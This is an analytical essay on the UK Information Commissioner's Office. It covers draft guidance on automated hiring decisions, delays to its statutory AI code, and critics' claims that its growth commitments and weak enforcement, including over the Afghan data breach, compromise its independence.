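This applies to every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. Having people design the software or type in the data isn't enough either. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the person was involved.

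A recruiter who scrolls through 1,900 names and clicks "confirm" would fail this test, while one who reads each application alongside its score, and is free to put the applicant through, would probably pass. But reading every application would use up most of the time the retailer hoped to save. It may prefer to accept that it is carrying out ADM and offer the safeguards, under which a person looks only at the cases that applicants challenge.

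The draft leaves out some very simple automation. If a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, the ICO considers that the system is just applying a human decision. The same reasoning might cover software that rejects every applicant without a forklift licence, provided the retailer set that rule and the software only applies it. Scoring a CV is clearly different, because the software evaluates the person.

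The ICO engaged with more than 30 employers for its report *Recruitment Rewired*, according to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*. The report found that many were probably making solely automated decisions without telling candidates properly, and Arnold & Porter note that several did not realise or acknowledge it. Reed Smith add that the human review employers claimed to carry out was often superficial or inconsistent. The employers volunteered, so they are not a representative sample, and those that did not take part may well be less careful.

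The old prohibition gave employers a strong reason to claim that a human was involved. The new rule weakens that incentive, because employers who admit to ADM now mostly have to provide safeguards. This is perhaps the best argument that the reform could help applicants as well as businesses, but it depends on the ICO enforcing its definition.

The draft guidance previews only part of the code. It covers automated decision-making under the UK GDPR but leaves out police decisions, which have their own provisions. It also leaves out how developers should handle personal data when they train models, although the code must cover that too.

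### Promised dates and actual ones

| Work | Original or later target | Position by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on AI agents | By June 2026 | Published in January 2026 |
| Consultation on ADM guidance | By autumn 2025 | Held from 31 March to 29 May 2026 |
| Final ADM guidance | Summer 2026 | Still to come |
| Statutory code on AI and ADM | Developed by mid-2026 | In preparation, and likely to take effect in 2027 |

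Ministers caused some of the delay to the code by making the Regulations almost eight months after their power to do so came fully into force. The ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (March 2026) reported that the regulator was still waiting for the Regulations and had begun preparatory work. The ICO could have published a draft before it had a duty to write one, but it would have had to guess the scope.

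The ICO has less of an excuse for the delay to its ADM guidance. Parliament settled the wording of the new rules in June 2025, although they did not take effect until February 2026. The consultation slipped from autumn to the end of 2025 and then to "Winter 2025/2026", as Slaughter and May noted, before it opened on 31 March 2026. The delay also affects the code, because the guidance will inform parts of it.

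In *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* (January 2026), Slaughter and May still expected the code to appear that year. The delay became clear on 29 May, when the ICO replied to ministers' request for a plan on safe AI innovation and listed developing the code among its work for 2026/27. Its strategy a year earlier had listed the same task for 2025/26.

The May letter, which Paul Arnold signed as chief executive, also contains smaller promises that need no approval from Parliament. Carey's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice* describes a resource to help small firms and public bodies check the data protection of off-the-shelf AI tools before buying them. Biometric Update's *UK ICO plans guidance to build public confidence in AI, biometrics deployments* mentions a simple guide for the public, modelled on the Green Cross Code, which teaches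 British children how to cross the road. Small employers may find these more useful than the code, and they could be available sooner.

Edwards resigned on 19 June 2026, and responsibility for the code now lies with the Information Commission, which still publishes under the initials ICO.

On 8 October the regulator opened a call for evidence on AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks such as booking or buying things with little supervision. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 37-page document covers security, transparency, accountability, ADM, fairness and purpose limitation, and lawful processing. For each theme, the regulator explains what it already expects and asks what organisations do in practice. The answers will inform the code, and Figueiredo (2026) reported in August that research on how AI affects children probably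 would too.

Agents make the test of meaningful human involvement harder to apply. An agent that searches for candidates, ranks them and writes to the unsuccessful ones may make several significant decisions before anyone looks at its work. The ICO's general position is that existing law still applies. Its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report of 13 November on AI in online advertising, concluded that agents create no new data protection requirements there but can change how organisations need to apply the existing ones. The ICO described its AI and ADM guidance as forthcoming and said the report's findings would inform the code.

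The call for evidence closed on 20 November, so a draft code that properly uses the responses is unlikely before 2027. The last stages take about two months, and longer parliamentary breaks do not count towards the 40-day period. For the code to take effect by the end of 2027, ministers would need to lay the final version before Parliament by late October. That gives the regulator roughly ten months to publish a draft, have the panel review it and revise it.

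## Whether the growth commitments put the regulator's independence at risk

The growth commitments gave ministers no control over the ICO's decisions, and the ICO later dropped the pledge that would have changed its enforcement most directly. But they made the regulator answerable to ministers for promises about growth, which is uncomfortable when it also regulates those ministers' departments. The best evidence against the ICO's independence, though, is its reluctance to take formal action against government, and that began years before Edwards' January 2025 letter.

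### What independence means for the ICO

Article 52 of the UK GDPR requires the ICO to act with complete independence, to stay free of outside influence and neither to seek nor to take instructions. A minister therefore can't order it to drop a case. But a regulator can also lose its independence if the people who run it depend on ministers for their jobs or budget and start to avoid upsetting them. The ICO is particularly exposed to this because government departments hold a great deal of sensitive personal data, and it must be willing to act when they break the law.

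Edwards was well protected from dismissal because, under the Data Protection Act 2018, removing a Commissioner required a vote in both Houses of Parliament. His appointment was more open to political influence. Under the 2021 vacancy notice, the new Commissioner was expected to "support the government deregulatory agenda", according to delli Santi's 2026 blog post for the Open Rights Group, *The ICO isn't doing its job*. About 30 MPs and peers asked the government to restart the recruitment. A later petition, Open Rights Group's *Reset the ICO*, calls for Parliament to appoint the Commissioner instead.

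A Conservative government chose Edwards and a Labour one asked him for growth commitments, so party loyalty doesn't explain his reply. The Open Rights Group was already complaining before the January letter that he agreed with whoever was in office. Its December briefing, *DUA Bill* (delli Santi, 2024), pointed out that Edwards had supported both governments' data bills, although the second left out several measures he had backed in the first.

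Later in January 2025, after Edwards had replied to ministers, the government removed the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority over concerns about growth. *DUA Bill* (delli Santi, 2025), the Open Rights Group's evidence to MPs that February, linked the removal to wider concern about the independence of UK regulators. Edwards would have known about the removal when he met the Chancellor in March. It probably didn't affect his promises, since he had already made the main ones in his letter to ministers.

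### Who objected to what

Some critics faulted ministers rather than the ICO. In evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025, a witness raised the government's request to regulators alongside its delays to AI legislation and gaps in regulators' resources. The charity Glitch objected to the stronger growth duty in the Regulating for Growth Bill. In *AI*, Glitch pointed out that ministers had promised AI legislation in 2024 but in 2026 announced a bill to make regulation encourage growth.

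The Open Rights Group criticised Edwards' commitments directly but briefly. In the 2026 blog post, delli Santi wrote that Edwards had "capitulated" to the government's demands. The February 2025 evidence has one sentence on the ICO's January reply, and most of its other 38 or so paragraphs cover the data bill and the ICO's enforcement record.

In the EU, pressure from regulators led Meta to pause its plans to train AI on users' data, and X agreed to suspend its use of such data. The ICO took a more tolerant line in the UK and then, according to delli Santi, presented this to ministers as an example of how it promotes growth. Delli Santi also says the ICO dropped complaints about Meta from the Open Rights Group and several members of the public without a meaningful investigation.

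The legal question is whether a company can rely on its legitimate interests to train a commercial model on people's posts, or must ask for their consent. The Open Rights Group wanted Parliament to require consent unless the developer releases the model and its data openly. This demand is the part of its case most relevant to the AI code, because the code must cover how developers use personal data.

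### Whether growth and data protection conflict

Edwards answered the general criticism in the ICO's post *How our approach to regulation is supporting economic growth* (2025), published on 17 March, the day he agreed his commitments with the Chancellor. He wrote that promoting innovation and protecting the public "go hand in hand". He argued that people who trust companies with their data are more willing to share it, and that companies that understand the rules are more willing to invest. He also presented the ICO's approach as its own choice, writing that it could regulate in a way that made businesses fearful but had chosen to reduce friction.

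The Open Rights Group accepts much of this. In its February 2025 evidence, the group argued that enforcing data protection law helps innovation by steering companies towards products that benefit people and stopping firms that break the rules from undercutting those that follow them. But it drew the opposite conclusion about the regulator's duties. Clause 90 of the data bill told the regulator to consider innovation, competition, crime prevention and security, and delli Santi argued that listing these separately treats them as reasons to enforce data protection law less. The group wanted the bill to state a clear duty to investigate infringements instead.

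Both sides can therefore agree that good regulation helps growth and still disagree about nearly every difficult case. Clear rules on automated hiring would help an employer that wants to comply and an applicant who wants to challenge a rejection. William Malcolm, the ICO's executive director for regulatory risk and innovation, made this argument for the code in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, saying it would help developers who mostly want to follow the law but need practical advice on safeguards. But a clear rule on whether Meta needs consent to train on family photographs would suit Meta if it didn't require consent and many of its users if it did.

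Edwards' post also gives no figure for harm prevented, although he estimates that the ICO enabled up to £140 million of value for businesses over five years, and he promises further savings. The omission is understandable in a post about growth, and harm prevented is hard to count, but it means ministers could check whether the ICO had met its savings target without learning whether people were any safer.

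### The enforcement record

The broadest criticism came on 21 November 2025, when more than 70 organisations, academics and lawyers wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. The signatories included Big Brother Watch, the Good Law Project and David Erdos, a Cambridge law professor who tracks the ICO's enforcement. In the letter, published by Open Rights Group as *Information Commissioner's Performance* (2025), they described a "collapse in enforcement activity" and asked for an inquiry.

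The letter and the evidence from delli Santi rely on these figures:

| Period | Formal action by the ICO | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | No GDPR enforcement notices and four GDPR fines totalling £633,000, against more than 40,000 complaints | Partly before Edwards took office |
| 2023–24 | One fine, two enforcement notices and 28 reprimands in the public sector; eight actions against private organisations | Before the growth letter |
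| 2024 | "Regulatory action" in one of 25,582 complaints | Before the growth letter |
| Year to February 2025 | No UK GDPR fines or enforcement notices against companies | Almost all before the growth letter |
| 2024–25 | Sharp falls in investigations, prosecutions, notices, fines and reprimands | Mostly before the growth letter |

The growth commitments can't have caused a decline that mostly happened before Edwards made them. They may have made it harder to reverse, since a regulator that has promised to reduce friction will find it awkward to start issuing large fines. These figures end too early to show whether that happened. The complaints figure counts only formal action, so it omits complaints that led only to advice or a correction.

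Edwards had reasons for using fewer penalties. Soon after his appointment he introduced a policy for public bodies that favours engagement and public reprimands over fines. A reprimand is a written notice, without legal force, that an organisation has broken the law. One decent argument for this approach is that fining a hospital takes money away from patient care. Edwards also said publicly that fines against big technology companies were ineffective, which his predecessor, Elizabeth Denham, disputed. The ICO's work on advertising cookies gives his view some support, since nearly all of the UK's top 1,000 websites eventually passed its checks.

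According to the Open Rights Group letter, the ICO's review found that reported breaches in the public sector rose by an average of 11% after it adopted the policy, and complaints about public bodies rose by 8%. In the justice sector, complaints rose by as much as 21%. The signatories see this as evidence that weaker enforcement makes organisations careless, but the increases could also reflect more cyberattacks or better reporting.

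The Home Office's record is more persuasive, because it shows one department breaking the law repeatedly. The ICO reprimanded it three times in 2022, including for recording and publishing conversations with victims of the Windrush scandal without their consent. The department had also answered more than 22,000 requests for personal data late. The ICO reprimanded it again in 2024. Delli Santi proposed limiting how many reprimands an organisation could receive before the regulator had to take stronger action, which seems sensible given that the Home Office had received four.

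### The Afghan data breach

The Ministry of Defence leaked a spreadsheet with details of about 19,000 people trying to escape the Taliban. In the 2026 post, delli Santi cites reports linking the breach to at least 49 deaths. The ICO decided not to open a formal investigation, and the November 2025 letter also criticises it for not recording how it reached that decision.

At a hearing of Onwurah's committee, Edwards strongly defended the decision not to investigate the ministry's data breach. But the argument against fining public bodies doesn't justify that decision, because an investigation need not end in a fine. The ICO could have investigated and then issued a binding order to change how the ministry handles data. An investigation would also have given the public an independent account of what went wrong. Onwurah described the breach as an "institutional failure" that raised serious questions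 for both the government and the ICO.

I think this case damages the ICO's reputation for independence much more than anything in the growth letter. It involves a government department, a very serious breach and a decision that the regulator could make alone. But it has little to do with growth, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a result of the commitments.

### Advertising, complaints and the growth duty

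The November 2025 letter links growth to weak enforcement most clearly when it discusses advertising. It accuses the ICO of treating its duty to promote growth and innovation as a reason to tolerate breaches of rules that protect people from predatory adverts, micro-targeting and political profiling.

The first half of this criticism is fair. The ICO proposed to relax enforcement of consent rules while they were still law, and offered this to ministers as a growth measure. In its own guidance, which delli Santi quotes, the government warns that the growth duty "does not legitimise non-compliance with other duties or objectives". The second half goes too far, because Edwards' pledge covered only low-risk advertising, not behavioural profiles.

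The signatories' concern about complaints may matter more for AI. The ICO had proposed to record many complaints without investigating them, and by May 2026 it had adopted a new complaints policy. A job applicant can complain to the ICO if an employer ignores a challenge to an automated rejection. If the ICO only records the complaint, the applicant may only be able to sue. The Open Rights Group wants people to be able to appeal to a tribunal, which is free to use, when the ICO closes their complaints.

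### Making pledges to the ministers it regulates

Edwards agreed the commitments with the Chancellor rather than accepting them as instructions, and most of them concerned training and guidance that ministers could reasonably want from any regulator. The advertising pledge was different because it concerned which breaches of the law the ICO would pursue, a choice that a regulator should make without negotiating with a minister. The ICO later dropped the pledge, which suggests that it kept its freedom, although it did so partly because businesses told it the pledge would be of little use.

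The ICO also needed ministers to legislate for the AI code, the experimentation regime and a permanent change to the advertising rules. Regulators often ask for new laws, which is not improper, but a regulator that wants several things from a government has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The relationship has since become closer, with the ICO signing a memorandum of understanding with the government. According to delli Santi, ministers described this as a relationship of "partnership rather than opposition", which is a strange description because the ICO may have to investigate them.

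Ministers can make a good case that the code itself doesn't threaten the ICO's independence, because the Regulations deliberately leave its content to the ICO and ministers can't reject the final text. Delli Santi saw a threat in the data bill's requirement to consult the Secretary of State on codes. This was less of a change than delli Santi suggested, because the 2018 Act already required the same for the data-sharing code.

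The Open Rights Group has softened another of its claims. In 2025, it told MPs that after the previous government's data bill fell, Edwards had directed staff to carry out as much of it as possible. In its 2026 account, it says the ICO would review which proposals it could salvage "where legislative changes were not strictly required". Such a review is fairly ordinary, though Edwards was not very tactful in expressing his disappointment at losing the bill.

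The Financial Conduct Authority was more open than the ICO about the trade-off between growth and public protection when it asked ministers to accept greater risks. This helps protect its independence, because ministers who have agreed to more risk will find it harder to blame the regulator when something goes wrong. Edwards wrote in March that promoting innovation would not weaken protection of the public, which leaves the ICO more open to blame if it does.

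But the ICO could not easily have copied the FCA. The risk falls on people whose data an organisation loses or misuses, and ministers can't accept it on their behalf. Some of those organisations are government departments, such as the Ministry of Defence, so the ICO would in effect be asking ministers how many of the government's own breaches they would tolerate.

### What European institutions and Parliament concluded

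The EU has an interest in the ICO's independence. Its adequacy decisions let companies send personal data to the UK without extra safeguards, on the basis that UK law protects the data to an equivalent standard. In the February 2025 evidence, delli Santi lists several warnings from members of the European Parliament about the ICO's independence, and says the European Commission shared their concerns. A European Parliament report on the EU's trade agreement with the UK also criticised the ICO's "very low rates of hard enforcement".

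Most of these warnings concerned the previous government's bill, which never became law. The European Commission renewed the UK's adequacy decisions in December 2025, after the DUA Act had passed and Edwards had made his commitments, so neither had caused the UK to lose its adequacy status. But the Commission was judging UK data protection as a whole and could renew the decisions without approving of the growth commitments.

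Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the ICO how it would balance protection from AI with the requirement to prioritise growth. Malcolm replied that the two "do not need to be in tension" and that the ICO would not hesitate to use its powers when it saw harm. He pointed to new powers in the DUA Act to compel witnesses and demand technical reports. He also told the committee that the ICO could not veto a new AI product, even when a developer had to consult it about a high-risk use of data.

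In its September 2026 report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights was more concerned with gaps like this one than with Edwards' promises. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, the report has 59 findings, of which 20 are recommendations. The committee said the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, but had also taken important steps on some risks. The committee argued that protecting human rights need not prevent growth, and quoted a witness who said "the only growth worth having is one that protects human rights".

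The Joint Committee on Human Rights' main proposal is an AI bill with a single, independent oversight body. The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), says this body should be able to write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing, so it would overlap with the ICO's work on the AI code. The committee also wants stronger rules on automated decisions, only months after the DUA Act relaxed them.

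Other critics want to reform the existing regulator. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, who oversees how the Scottish police use data such as fingerprints and facial images, has backed the Open Rights Group's campaign, according to the commissioner's *Commissioner signs petition to reset the ICO*. The government had until 14 November to answer the committee's proposals for a new body, but had not replied by 17 November.
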